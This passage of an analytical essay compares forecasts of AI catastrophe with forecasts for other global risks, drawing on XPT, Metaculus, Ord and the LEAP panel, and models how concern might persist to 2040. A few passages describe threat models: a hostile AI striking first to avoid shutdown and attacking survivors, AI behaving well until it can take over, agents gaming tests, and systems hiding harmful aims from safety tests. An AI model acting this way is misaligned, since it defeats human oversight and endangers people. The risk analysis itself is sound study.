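The weakness of the method is that it rewards participants for predicting the group's forecasts, not for the accuracy of their own. Suppose a participant finds a serious mistake in the usual case for a low risk and concludes that the true figure is 30%. If she correctly predicts that the superforecasters will say 2%, she gets the same reward whether her own forecast is 30% or 2%. She has no financial reason to hide the mistake, but she also had none to look for it. If the whole group has missed something, the participants who best predict its mistake earn the most.

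### Choosing between poor methods

Surveys and tournaments are only some of the ways to estimate existential risk. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox collected 67 published estimates for 13 kinds of danger. They found no method best overall when they compared how well each uses the available evidence, how it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group can apply it, and how useful its results are for policy.

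The doomsday argument was very easy to use but did very badly on the other three criteria. It treats the present as a random point in human history, so there is a 2.5% chance that we are in the last 2.5% of that history. In that case, the remaining time is at most 2.5 / 97.5, or 1/39, of the time so far. If humans have existed for 200,000 years, this gives a 2.5% chance of extinction within about 5,100 years. Another version of the argument gives a 20% chance of extinction within a century. The argument uses no evidence about AI, nuclear weapons or any other specific danger, so Beard and colleagues think it is useful at most for choosing a starting probability.

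Other researchers multiply the probabilities of several steps, as Carlsmith did for AI. For example, they estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on dangerous influenza viruses by multiplying the chance that a worker becomes infected by the chance that the infection then escapes control. Two groups used this model and got answers that differed by a factor of more than ten million. A clear formula lets readers see where each number enters the calculation, but it cannot make up for a lack of evidence about what those numbers should be.

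Beard and colleagues also criticise existential risk researchers for still citing poor estimates when better ones exist. For example, one widely cited figure for supervolcanic eruptions is higher than most others, and many volcanologists consider it too pessimistic. Beard and colleagues recommend wider use of structured methods for consulting experts, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts typically answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own answers.

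The XPT was close to what they had asked for. It recorded the participants' arguments much better than a simple poll would have, but did not produce an agreed probability.

Forecasts can also change the outcome they predict, and no method can fully solve this problem. If people take a high estimate seriously, they may spend more on safety or slow AI development, which would make the estimate too high. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will continue to reduce risks about as much as they do now. A forecaster who estimates what will actually happen has to predict how society will respond, including to forecasts like her own. Two people who agree about the technology can therefore give very different figures.

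### Decisions still need a probability

Critics have good reason to distrust the exact figures, but people who make decisions can't avoid probabilities altogether. A government that decides how much to spend on AI safety is acting as if the risk were above or below some level, whether or not it names one.

Suppose a government is considering a measure that would cut the chance of a global catastrophe from AI by a tenth. It counts only the 800 million or more deaths, and values preventing each one at $1 million, which makes the loss at least $800 trillion. If the chance of a catastrophe is p, the expected benefit of the measure is

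p × 0.1 × $800 trillion = p × $80 trillion

If the measure costs $80 billion, it is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.1%. The superforecasters' 2.13% and the experts' 12% both lead to the same decision, so the government doesn't need to know which group is right. If the measure costs $4 trillion, p has to be above 5%, so the measure is worthwhile on the experts' estimate but not on the superforecasters'.

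A critic could fairly object that the two groups' medians aren't the limits of reasonable opinion, and that the true range extends far below 2.13%. If the chance of a catastrophe were 1 in 15 million, the measure would be worth only about $5 million. But to reject the $80 billion measure on these assumptions, the critic has to make a probability claim of their own, that the risk is below 0.1%, rather than just point out that nobody knows the risk.

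Beard and colleagues likewise argue that people need numbers to set priorities among dangers, and to judge technologies that reduce one risk while increasing another. A subjective probability is still open to criticism, because whoever gives it has to explain how they arrived at it. Publishing 2.13% without a range or any reasons suggests far more precision than anyone has, but refusing to give a number makes it harder for others to notice a mistake. The superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, so when it did, they had clearly been wrong about the pace of progress. Had they called it "unlikely in the near future", they could still be arguing about what they meant.

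## How the AI figures compare with those for other catastrophes

Four sources estimate the risk from AI alongside several others, such as nuclear war and pandemics. In each of them, AI ranks first or joint first as a cause of extinction or the nearest equivalent, but it does not always rank first for smaller catastrophes. The XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear war almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100.

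### The estimates side by side

The oldest figures come from a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford in July 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the participants' median guesses at the probability of disasters before 2100 that would kill at least a million people, at least a billion, or everyone. A billion was about 15% of the world's population at the time, so that level is close to the usual threshold for a global catastrophe, but it has no five-year limit. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high.

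Ord's 2020 estimates cover about a hundred years and, on his broad definition, include catastrophes that people survive.

The XPT's organisers feared that open discussion of the worst pathogen scenarios would spread dangerous ideas, so they kept those scenarios out of the main tournament and asked about them in private surveys. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that 73 superforecasters but only seven biorisk experts completed the final survey.

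Where a cell has two figures, the first is for the smaller event and the second for the larger. A dash means there is no separate figure, and an asterisk marks figures that cannot be compared directly with the others in their row.

| | 2008 poll | Ord, 2020* | XPT superforecasters, 2022 | XPT experts, 2022 | Metaculus, June 2022 | Metaculus, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event | 1 billion deaths / extinction | Existential catastrophe | 10% die / fewer than 5,000 left | 10% die / fewer than 5,000 left | 10% die / population falls 95% | 10% die / population falls 95% |
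| End date | 2100 | About 2120 | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 | 2100 |
| AI | 5% / 5% | 10% | 2.13% / 0.38% | 12% / 3% | 3.06% / 1.56% | 6.16% / 3.39% |
| Engineered pathogens | 10% / 2%* | 3.3% | 0.8% / 0.01% | 3% / 1% | 2.21% / 0.07% | 1.52% / 0.07% |
| Natural pandemics | 5% / 0.05%* | 0.01% | 1% / 0.0018% | 0.85% / 0.01% | 0.51% / – | 0.62% / – |
| Nuclear war | 10% / 1% | 0.1% | 4% / 0.074% | 8% / 0.55% | 1.87% / 0.06% | 2.86% / 0.06% |
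| Climate | – | 0.1% | – | – | 0.51% / 0.01% | 0.00% / 0.00% |
| Nanotechnology | 10% / 5%* | – | – | – | 0.17% / 0.06% | 0.02% / 0.01% |
| All causes | – / 19% | 16.7% | 9.05% / 1% | 20% / 6% | 9.3% / 1.9% | 12.2% / 3.7% |

In the 2008 poll, the pandemic figures cover only the single deadliest outbreak of each kind. The nanotechnology figures cover only weapons, and participants gave accidents 1% and 0.5%. Metaculus' climate figures include attempts to engineer the climate, and 0.00% means less than 0.005%.

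The Metaculus totals combine the separate causes, including a category for other risks, as if they were independent. For a global catastrophe in September 2023, the calculation is

1 − (0.9384 × 0.9848 × 0.9848 × 0.9714 × 0.9998 × 0.9938) = 12.2%

The forum post with these forecasts gives totals of about 17% for a catastrophe and 1.9% for near extinction, but these totals are inconsistent with its other figures. The 1.9% total is lower than the 3.39% for AI alone. It matches the June 2022 forecasts, so it is probably left over from before the update.

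AI's share of the total risk varies widely between forecasts. It is 26% for extinction in the 2008 poll, 38% for the superforecasters, 60% for Ord and 93% for Metaculus in September 2023. These shares are rough because medians from separate questions need not add up. For example, the superforecasters' figures for extinction from AI, pathogens, nuclear war and natural causes sum to less than half of the 1% they gave for all causes.

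In one undated set of community predictions, Metaculus users put the chance that a global catastrophe would be due to AI at 34%, nuclear war at 30%, engineered organisms at 27%, natural pandemics at 11%, climate at 6%, nanotechnology at 3% and anything else at 21%. These add up to 132%. If each catastrophe has only one cause, the chances should total 100%, and scaling them down proportionally reduces AI's share to 26%.

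Comparing causes within a column is safer than comparing columns. The Forecasting Research Institute found that XPT participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons, so some of the difference between groups may reflect general pessimism. The columns are also not independent. Aird, who compiled a database of existential risk estimates, warns that many of the people in it had probably seen one another's estimates. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) advises against combining such estimates without first checking how they might interact, and averaging the columns here would combine different groups' estimates of different events.

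The order of the smaller risks is uncertain, even within a column. Ord considers engineered pathogens 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe, whereas the superforecasters considered nuclear war 7.4 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. Their estimates of the relative likelihood of the two risks differ by a factor of nearly 250, and Ord's broader definition seems unlikely to explain a gap that large.

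AI's lead over nuclear war is more robust. Ord wrote that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (Aird, 2020) calls that range surprisingly precise for such a subject. Even if Ord's figure for AI is three times too high and his figure for nuclear war is three times too low, AI is still 11 times as likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

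Newer estimates for the other dangers are harder to add to the table. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists, whose median estimate was a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people by 2045. At the same yearly rate, the chance by 2100 would be about 17%. That is higher than any nuclear figure in the table, but the death threshold is one-eightieth of that for a global catastrophe.

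### Why an AI catastrophe might leave fewer survivors

In September 2023, Metaculus gave AI about 2.2 times the chance that it gave nuclear war of causing a global catastrophe, but 56 times the chance of causing near extinction. Most of the second difference comes from what forecasters expected to happen once a catastrophe had begun:

AI: 3.39% / 6.16% = 55% of catastrophes lead to near extinction

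Nuclear war: 0.06% / 2.86% = 2.1%

The same division gives these results for the other groups:

| | AI | Engineered pathogens | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 poll | 100% | 20% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters | 18% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| XPT experts | 25% | 33% | 7% |
| Metaculus, September 2023 | 55% | 4.6% | 2.1% |

A nuclear war ends once the countries involved have used or lost their weapons. People may go on dying from hunger and radiation, but nobody is trying to kill the survivors in Patagonia or New Zealand. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, Ord said there was no known scientific pathway from an all-out war with current arsenals to human extinction. A natural pathogen also cannot deliberately adapt when people isolate themselves or develop a vaccine.

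A hostile AI could go on to attack the survivors of a catastrophe. Some XPT teams argued that it would have a reason to attack first so that nobody could shut it down, and the same reason would apply to survivors who might rebuild and try again. An AI that had killed 800 million people while armies and governments resisted would also have shown that it was very capable, and the remaining defenders would probably be weaker than those it had beaten. Other teams thought that AI systems might kill people unintentionally, by using up resources that people need or by fighting one another.

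In reply, sceptics pointed to survivors in remote places and said that an AI might look for resources in space rather than on Earth. They can also object that many AI catastrophes would not involve a hostile AI. A nuclear war started by a faulty AI warning system would presumably leave as many survivors as any other nuclear war. If terrorists use AI to design a pathogen, the disaster should resemble other engineered pandemics.

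The ratio therefore depends on which kind of AI catastrophe a forecaster has in mind. Suppose that a hostile AI would always kill nearly everyone, and that only 5% of other AI catastrophes would lead to near extinction, roughly Metaculus' ratio for engineered pathogens. If x is the share of AI catastrophes that involve a hostile AI, the 55% means that

x + 0.05 × (1 − x) = 0.55

which makes x about 53%. The community's near-extinction share had dropped to 30% by June 2026, and on the same assumptions that makes x about 26%. Two people could thus agree on how deadly each kind of disaster would be and still give very different ratios.

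The biorisk experts thought a third of catastrophes from engineered pathogens would lead to extinction, a higher share than the AI experts gave for AI, which suggests that high ratios are not unique to AI. Only seven people answered, so the exact figure is unreliable. A plausible reason for the high share is that someone who wanted to kill everyone could try to design a pathogen without the weaknesses that have limited natural epidemics.

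### How other risks rose and fell

People may lower a risk estimate because they have reduced the danger or learned that it was never as large as they feared. Ord uses climate change to illustrate both. Many of the direst predictions assumed the worst of four standard scenarios for greenhouse gases, but efforts to cut emissions have helped put the world on a path between the two lowest.

The second change came from research on climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubled. For forty years, scientists estimated that it was probably between 1.5°C and 4.5°C, with about a one in six chance that it was higher. The United Nations' climate panel has now narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C and puts a 95% chance on a value below 5°C. The best and worst outcomes are both less likely as a result, and existential risk fell because most of it had come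 from the worst ones.

Ord concluded that the existential risk from climate change was down. A commenter on a forum copy of *The Precipice Revisited* thought "mixed" might be a better description, given the recent run of extreme heat. Metaculus' estimate for a climate catastrophe also fell, from 0.51% to almost nothing. But the panel had published its new range in 2021, before the 0.51% forecast, so some other change, perhaps in who was forecasting, must explain much of the drop.

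The evidence is most clearly reassuring for asteroids, since people already had a long safety record to go on. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *The Precipice*, Ord argues that humanity has survived for 2,000 centuries, so the existential risk from nature is probably below one in 2,000 per century. If that risk were 1% per century, the chance of surviving this long would have been about two in a billion.

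Astronomers have since found most of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across and calculated that none of them is due to hit Earth in the next hundred years. If the chance of such an impact in any given century is one in 5,000, ruling out 95% of these asteroids lowers the estimate for this century to about one in 100,000. The estimate falls because astronomers know more about the asteroids.

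Nanotechnology dropped down the list without any comparable discovery. In 2008, the Oxford participants gave molecular nanotechnology weapons a 5% chance of causing extinction, the same as superintelligent AI. Such weapons would rely on machines that build things atom by atom, and some people feared that the machines might copy themselves without limit. In 2022, Metaculus gave nanotechnology a 0.06% chance of causing near extinction and AI a 1.56% chance. By then, AI had advanced quickly, but nobody had built the self-copying machines or shown that they were impossible or safe.

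Some forecasters remained concerned about nanotechnology. Ord put it in a group of five "other" risks, along with dystopias, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments, and gave the group a combined 2%, an average of 0.4% each. That average is four times his figure for nuclear war. Aird suggested that nanotechnology might be one of the larger risks in the group.

Nuclear war has stayed on the list of global catastrophic risks since the mid-twentieth century. Eighty-one years without a nuclear catastrophe are only weak evidence of safety. Even with a 1% chance every year since 1945, there would have been a 44% chance of avoiding one until now. Governments reduced the danger by cutting their stockpiles after 1986, but they could reverse those cuts. In his 2024 talk, Ord considered the risk higher than when he wrote his book. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last major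 arms treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in 2026, and a foundation that had provided about 45% of funding for nuclear peace work had withdrawn.

Pandemics have stayed on the list too, despite impressive progress on vaccines. Before Covid, the fastest anyone had developed a vaccine was ten years, according to Ord, but several Covid vaccines were ready within one. He was disappointed that Britain and the United States spent little on preparing for a worse pandemic, even after Covid had killed perhaps 25 million people. That low spending counts against the sceptics' argument that society will respond to smaller AI accidents in time to prevent a catastrophe.

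The Oxford participants gave five of the dangers in the table at least a 5% chance of killing a billion people. Fifteen years later, three of those were still at 1% or more on Metaculus: AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear war. Natural pandemics would also count if the cut-off were 0.5%. Both the respondents and the dangers had changed, so this is a very rough guide to how long people keep rating a risk as serious.

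### Could similar evidence arrive for AI?

For AI, the closest equivalent to an asteroid catalogue would be a reliable way to read a system's goals. If researchers could examine every powerful system and confirm that none was harmful, the estimated risk might fall quickly. But an asteroid found to be harmless stays harmless for as long as astronomers can predict its orbit, while AI companies keep training new systems, and researchers would have to check each one. Unlike asteroids, AI agents may also try to game a test, as those that attacked Hugging Face did.

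Research on climate sensitivity suggests a slower way to rule out the worst cases without identifying every dangerous AI system. Researchers might gradually establish whether AI systems become easier or harder to control as they become more capable. But that relationship could change with each new training method, whereas the physics of carbon dioxide stays the same. Researchers could also find that more capable systems are harder to control.

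Some evidence of this kind already exists. Around 2019, the leading systems were game-playing agents with no information about human values, and nobody knew how to provide it. Companies have since trained language models on an enormous amount of human writing about right and wrong. Ord said in 2024 that the challenge had shifted from giving AI systems enough information about ethics to making them care about it. He also found it reassuring that language models were not inherently agents, though he expected people to build agents out of them, as companies have now done. But he worried about the race between large companies and about a Microsoft chatbot that had threatened its users, and his overall verdict on AI was "mixed".

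Concern about AI could also fade, as concern about nanotechnology did, if progress stalled long enough for people to lose interest. That comparison is weaker than it was in 2008, when both dangers were hypothetical. Self-copying nanomachines still do not exist, while millions of people use AI and companies compete to improve it. Even if progress stopped, existing systems could still be misused, much as nuclear weapons remained a danger after the Cold War.

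Nuclear war also shows that a danger can count as a global catastrophic risk even when few people expect it to end humanity. The superforecasters gave it a 0.074% chance of causing extinction but a 4% chance of killing a tenth of the world's people. Strong evidence that many people would survive an AI catastrophe should sharply lower the near-extinction forecasts, but AI could still count as a global catastrophic risk in 2040.

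## How much of the risk lies after 2040

People in 2040 will rate the risk from AI by the danger they still see ahead. A forecaster who expects nearly all the risk to fall after 2060 should therefore expect to be about as worried in 2040 as she is now, unless she learns something important before then.

### Splitting the tournament's forecasts

The XPT's participants estimated the probability of a global catastrophe from AI by 2030, 2050 and 2100, but not by 2040. One way to get a figure for 2040 is to assume that the yearly risk stays constant between 2030 and 2050.

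The AI experts' medians were 0.35%, 5% and 12%. Their chance of avoiding a catastrophe was therefore 99.65% to the end of 2030, 95% to the end of 2050 and 88% to the end of 2100. If the yearly risk is constant, the 2030s and the 2040s each multiply the chance of avoiding one by the same factor, f:

99.65% × f × f = 95%, so f = √(0.95 / 0.9965) = 0.9764

Chance of avoiding a catastrophe to the end of 2040: 99.65% × 0.9764 = 97.3%

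Chance of a catastrophe by then: 100% − 97.3% = 2.7%

Chance of one between 2041 and 2100, if none has come: 1 − 88% / 97.3% = 9.6%

The superforecasters' medians of 0.01%, 0.73% and 2.13% give about 0.4% by 2040 and 1.8% afterwards.

The assumption of constant risk has a limited effect on these estimates. If all the risk that experts forecast for 2030 to 2050 fell before 2040, the risk for the rest of the century would be 7.4%, and if it all fell after 2040, it would be 11.7%. For the superforecasters, the range is 1.4% to 2.1%.

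Someone who held the experts' beliefs would therefore expect her estimate to average 9.6% in 2040 if no catastrophe had happened, which is not much lower than the 12% she started with. On the superforecasters' figures, the average would be 1.8%, which counts as serious if the threshold is 1% but not if it is 5%.

The XPT experts and the superforecasters both put most of the risk after 2040. The experts put less than a quarter of it in the years to 2040, and the superforecasters about a sixth. By contrast, the Metaculus users' median date for an AI catastrophe, if one happens this century, was June 2036.

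The medians do not describe any one person's beliefs, though. Suppose three experts give 5%, 1% and 10% for a catastrophe by 2050, and 5%, 12% and 30% for one by 2100. The medians are 5% and 12%, which imply a 7.4% chance of a catastrophe between 2050 and 2100 if none has happened by 2050. The experts' own forecasts imply chances of 0%, 11% and 22%. The XPT's forecasts also date from October 2022, and AI has changed a great deal since then.

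### What a newer panel expects

The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a panel known as LEAP about once a month since June 2025. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The first three surveys drew answers from 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

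Experts earn up to $2,000 a year for taking part. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys, and superforecasters spent 90.

The organisers tried to correct for who chose to reply. About 28% of the experts who responded had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of those invited, so they gave that group's answers less weight. They gave more weight to staff of leading AI companies, who made up 18% of those invited but only 8% of those who replied. Neither adjustment changed the overall results much. Weighting can't correct for everything, such as any difference between economists interested enough in AI to answer monthly surveys and those who aren't.

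In May and June 2026, the panel estimated how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe, using the same 10% threshold as the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results separately for two possible paths for AI by 2030. Under slow progress, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Under rapid progress, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work.

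The median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. Splitting these figures in the same way as the XPT's gives:

| | Catastrophe by the end of 2040 | Catastrophe in 2041–2100, if none by then |
|---|---|---|
| XPT AI experts, 2022 | 2.7% | 9.6% |
| XPT superforecasters, 2022 | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| LEAP experts, 2026, rapid progress | 3.0% | 7.2% |
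| LEAP experts, 2026, slow progress | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Whether AI still counts as a serious risk could therefore depend on the pace of progress. AI would meet a 5% threshold under rapid progress but not under slow progress, and it would meet a 1% threshold under both. The two scenarios also differ widely in AI's share of the total risk, which Metaculus might compare with the threshold instead. The median LEAP expert attributed about 67% of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI under rapid progress, and about 30% under slow progress.

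It is harder to tell how likely the panel thinks each path is, because the question asked what share of panelists would choose each description in 2030. In 2025 the average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. An expert could be certain that progress will fall near the border between moderate and rapid, and answer 40% for rapid because she expects 40% of the panel to call it that. Her answer would not be the probability she gives to rapid progress. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanked the institute for revising its description of the results after readers pointed out that it had treated these shares as probabilities.

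### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI differ by decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

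LEAP's members forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists. In spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it happens, the experts' forecast was a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance before 2100, with a median year of 2047 if it happens.

After accounting for the condition, the chance of AGI is only about 20% by 2039 (80% times 25%) and 40% by 2050 (80% times 50%).

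Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner. In a July 2026 copy of the site's list of AGI questions, their forecast for the first general AI system was October 2032. That question requires one system to pass a long Turing test, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. It does not require the system to outperform strong professionals in every office job, so a person could forecast 2032 under this definition and a much later date under the other without contradiction.

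Some specialists expect a narrower milestone even earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines this as the point when a company working on AGI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

These dates are all uncertain. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by five groups of experts, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none seemed especially reliable.

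LEAP's results suggest that its members may still underestimate how fast AI will progress. In April and May 2026, they forecast the longest software task that an AI system would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long it takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model. The forecast could still prove accurate, but only if progress nearly stopped for more than seven months.

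### How much AI will matter by 2040

LEAP's experts have answered one question about 2040 twice. It uses a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver, which ranks technologies by their effect on society in the way the Richter scale ranks earthquakes. The panel assigns probabilities to six levels:

- Level 5 is a technology of the month, such as a leading brand of windscreen wiper.
- Level 6 is a technology of the year, such as the video recorder.
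- Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards or social media.
- Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity or the car.
- Level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture or the Industrial Revolution.
- Level 10 is an event that changes the fate of the planet, such as the rise of humans.

The panel first answered in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026:

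| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' average chance of Level 8 or above | 63% | 70% |
| Experts' average chance of Level 9 or above | 32% | 35% |
| Average level, experts who answered both times | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Average level, superforecasters who answered both times | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Average level, members of the public | 7.18 | 7.25 |
| Experts who thought Level 8 most likely, among those who answered both times | 38% | 53% |

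In 2026, the experts gave 35% to Level 8, 24% to Level 9 and 11% to Level 10. The superforecasters gave slightly lower figures of 34%, 23% and 8.5%. In 2025, the superforecasters most often chose Level 7 as the most likely level (38% of them), but in 2026 they most often chose Level 8 (43%).

Individual forecasts moved in both directions, which the averages do not show. Most participants (74%) stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. The shift in the averages is still informative because both averages cover the same people, so a change in who answered cannot explain it.

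Electricity is at Level 8, so a high level does not imply a high risk of catastrophe. The low levels are better evidence of whether concern will last, because if AI in 2040 matters only as much as credit cards do, few people are likely to think it could kill a tenth of humanity. Between 2025 and 2026, the experts lowered their forecast for Level 7 or below from 37% to 30%. They now see a disappointing technology as a less likely reason for concern to fade, though still a plausible one.

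Nobody will score these answers because the organisers consider the scale too subjective to have a correct answer. They offered prizes for the most thoughtful explanations instead, so participants had a reason to think about the question but no financial reason to choose one level over another.

### Risk by date of arrival

Metaculus users think an earlier AGI would be more dangerous. A November 2025 copy of Metaculus' *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022) gives these forecasts:

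| AGI arrives in | Existential risk |
|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% |

A likely reason is that later arrival gives researchers and governments more time to prepare. LEAP's optimists and pessimists both made this argument about rapid progress. Nearly all of the fall in risk comes before 2040, and the risk is only about one percentage point lower for arrival in the 2060s or later than for arrival in the 2040s.

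If these figures are combined with the LEAP experts' timing forecasts, and AGI is assumed not to arrive before 2030, close to two-thirds of the existential risk comes from AGI that arrives after 2040. The experts' medians imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 60% chance between then and 2100. AGI by 2039 therefore adds 20% × 28%, or 5.6 percentage points of risk, and later AGI adds 60% × about 16%, or about 9.6 points.

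Using the Metaculus median of October 2032, AGI that arrives before 2040 adds at least 50% × 28%, or 14 percentage points, to the risk. AGI that arrives later adds at most 50% × 16%, or 8 points, so it accounts for at most a little over a third of the total. Both calculations combine the opinions of different groups. They also divide the risk by when AGI arrives, not when a catastrophe happens, and an AGI built in 2035 might not cause one until 2050.

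Another Metaculus forecast seems to conflict with the high figures for early AGI. The user-submitted question *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) stood at 2% in October 2025, with 142 forecasters. It closes at the start of 2036, so they must have been thinking mainly of an early AGI. For those who expect AGI by 2029, 48 of the 50 points of existential risk would have to come from outcomes other than extinction within five years of AGI.

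Those could include permanent AI control that leaves people alive, but extinction might also take longer. Metaculus users have also forecast when the last human would die if AI caused extinction before 2300. Their median was February 2046, more than 13 years after their median date for AGI. But only 71 people had answered, and nobody can earn points for correctly forecasting extinction, so the 2% may be lower than what users really believe.

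If both forecasts are right, people will probably still be alive several years after an early AGI, and many may be living with systems they consider dangerous. AI would then count as a serious risk in 2040 because dangerous systems would exist but would not yet have caused a catastrophe.

### Four situations in 2040

At the start of 2040, the world could be in one of four situations: AGI doesn't exist yet, AGI exists and people judge it safe, AGI exists and people judge it dangerous, or AI has already caused a global catastrophe. A persistence forecast is the chance of each situation multiplied by the chance that people in that situation rate AI as a serious risk, added up over all four.

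The table compares a forecaster who expects AGI early with one who expects it late. All the inputs are illustrative. Both forecasters divide the futures with AGI into 40% safe in people's judgement, 50% dangerous and 10% catastrophe, which isolates the effect of timing.

| Situation at the start of 2040 | Early-AGI forecaster | Late-AGI forecaster | Chance that people rate AI as a serious risk |
|---|---|---|---|
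| No AGI yet | 20% | 80% | 80% |
| AGI exists and people judge it safe | 32% | 8% | 10% |
| AGI exists and people judge it dangerous | 40% | 10% | 95% |
| AI has already caused a catastrophe | 8% | 2% | 50% |

The 10% for safe AGI is above zero because people might trust the current systems but still fear misuse or the next generation. People might also expect dangerous AGI to do great harm without killing a tenth of humanity, so that figure is 95% rather than 100%. After a catastrophe, any survivors would almost certainly consider AI dangerous, but there might be nobody left to publish a forecast.

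For the early-AGI forecaster, the total is

0.20 × 80% + 0.32 × 10% + 0.40 × 95% + 0.08 × 50% = 61%

and for the late-AGI forecaster it is

0.80 × 80% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.10 × 95% + 0.02 × 50% = 75%

The late-AGI forecaster thinks a catastrophe before 2040 is only a quarter as likely, but she is more confident that people will still be worried in 2040, because she thinks the main question about AGI will probably still be open then.

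How likely must "people judge it safe" be to bring the total below 50%? Let s be the chance of that outcome, and take any increase in s from the chance that people judge AGI dangerous. The early-AGI forecaster's total is then

88.4% − 0.85 × s

which falls below 50% once s is above about 45%. She would have to believe that, if AGI arrives by 2040 without causing a catastrophe, there is at least a 63% chance that people will judge it safe. An optimist could easily believe that. To reach 85%, the figure on question 1538, she would have to lower s to 4%.

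No value of s is high enough for the late-AGI forecaster. Even if people judged AGI safe in every future where it arrived without a catastrophe, her total would be 67%, because she puts the chance of no AGI by 2040 at 80%. With these inputs, no value of s is high enough for anyone who puts that chance above about 55%. The LEAP experts' medians imply a chance of about 80%.

Her answer depends instead on whether people will stay worried without AGI. She puts the chance of that at 80%, and her total would drop below 50% if it were less than about 48%. It could be that low if progress is slow, since LEAP's experts left a risk of only 1.5% for the rest of the century in that scenario. If a risk has to be at least 5% to count as serious, 30% might be a better input, which would make her total 35%. If 1% is enough, 95% seems reasonable, and her total would be 87%. Her forecast therefore depends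 more on the threshold, which question 1538 doesn't specify, than on whether anyone works out how to make AGI safe.

### Who would judge AGI safe

The companies that build AGI would know the most about it, but they would also have the most to gain from calling it safe. By 2040 governments could have the same conflict of interest, if their economies and armies depended on AGI. People could therefore wrongly judge AGI safe, and question 1538 might then resolve as "no" even though the danger had not fallen.

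Governments may judge the safety of AI systems themselves well before 2040. The median LEAP expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, just after that survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count towards the forecast because the models had already been released. If governments come to approve or block each major release, forecasters in 2040 will be able to use those decisions to help judge the risk, though a government may also block a system to keep it from a rival country.

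A few quiet years with AGI would be weak evidence of safety. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that AGI is safe or dangerous, and that a dangerous one would cause a catastrophe with a 5% chance each year. A dangerous AGI would then have a 77% chance of causing none in five years (0.95⁵). After five quiet years, her probability that it is dangerous should fall only from 50% to

0.77 / (0.77 + 1) = 44%

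If she thinks a dangerous AGI would behave well until it was strong enough to take over, it should fall even less.

Tests could move her estimate further, but to lower it from 50% to 5%, a test that every safe system passes would have to catch about 95% of dangerous ones. She would also need reason to believe the test was that accurate. Researchers could measure how often it caught harmful aims they had deliberately trained into weaker systems, but a more capable system might hide its aims better.

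Accidents are also likely to affect how people judge the risk. The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The panel thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely as not to come by 2035. A global catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people, so an accident that killed 50 would be weak evidence about the risk of one, but it could still frighten people for years. Some panelists expected accidents to lead to protective rules before anything worse happened. In that case, people might become more worried about AI just as the risk was falling.

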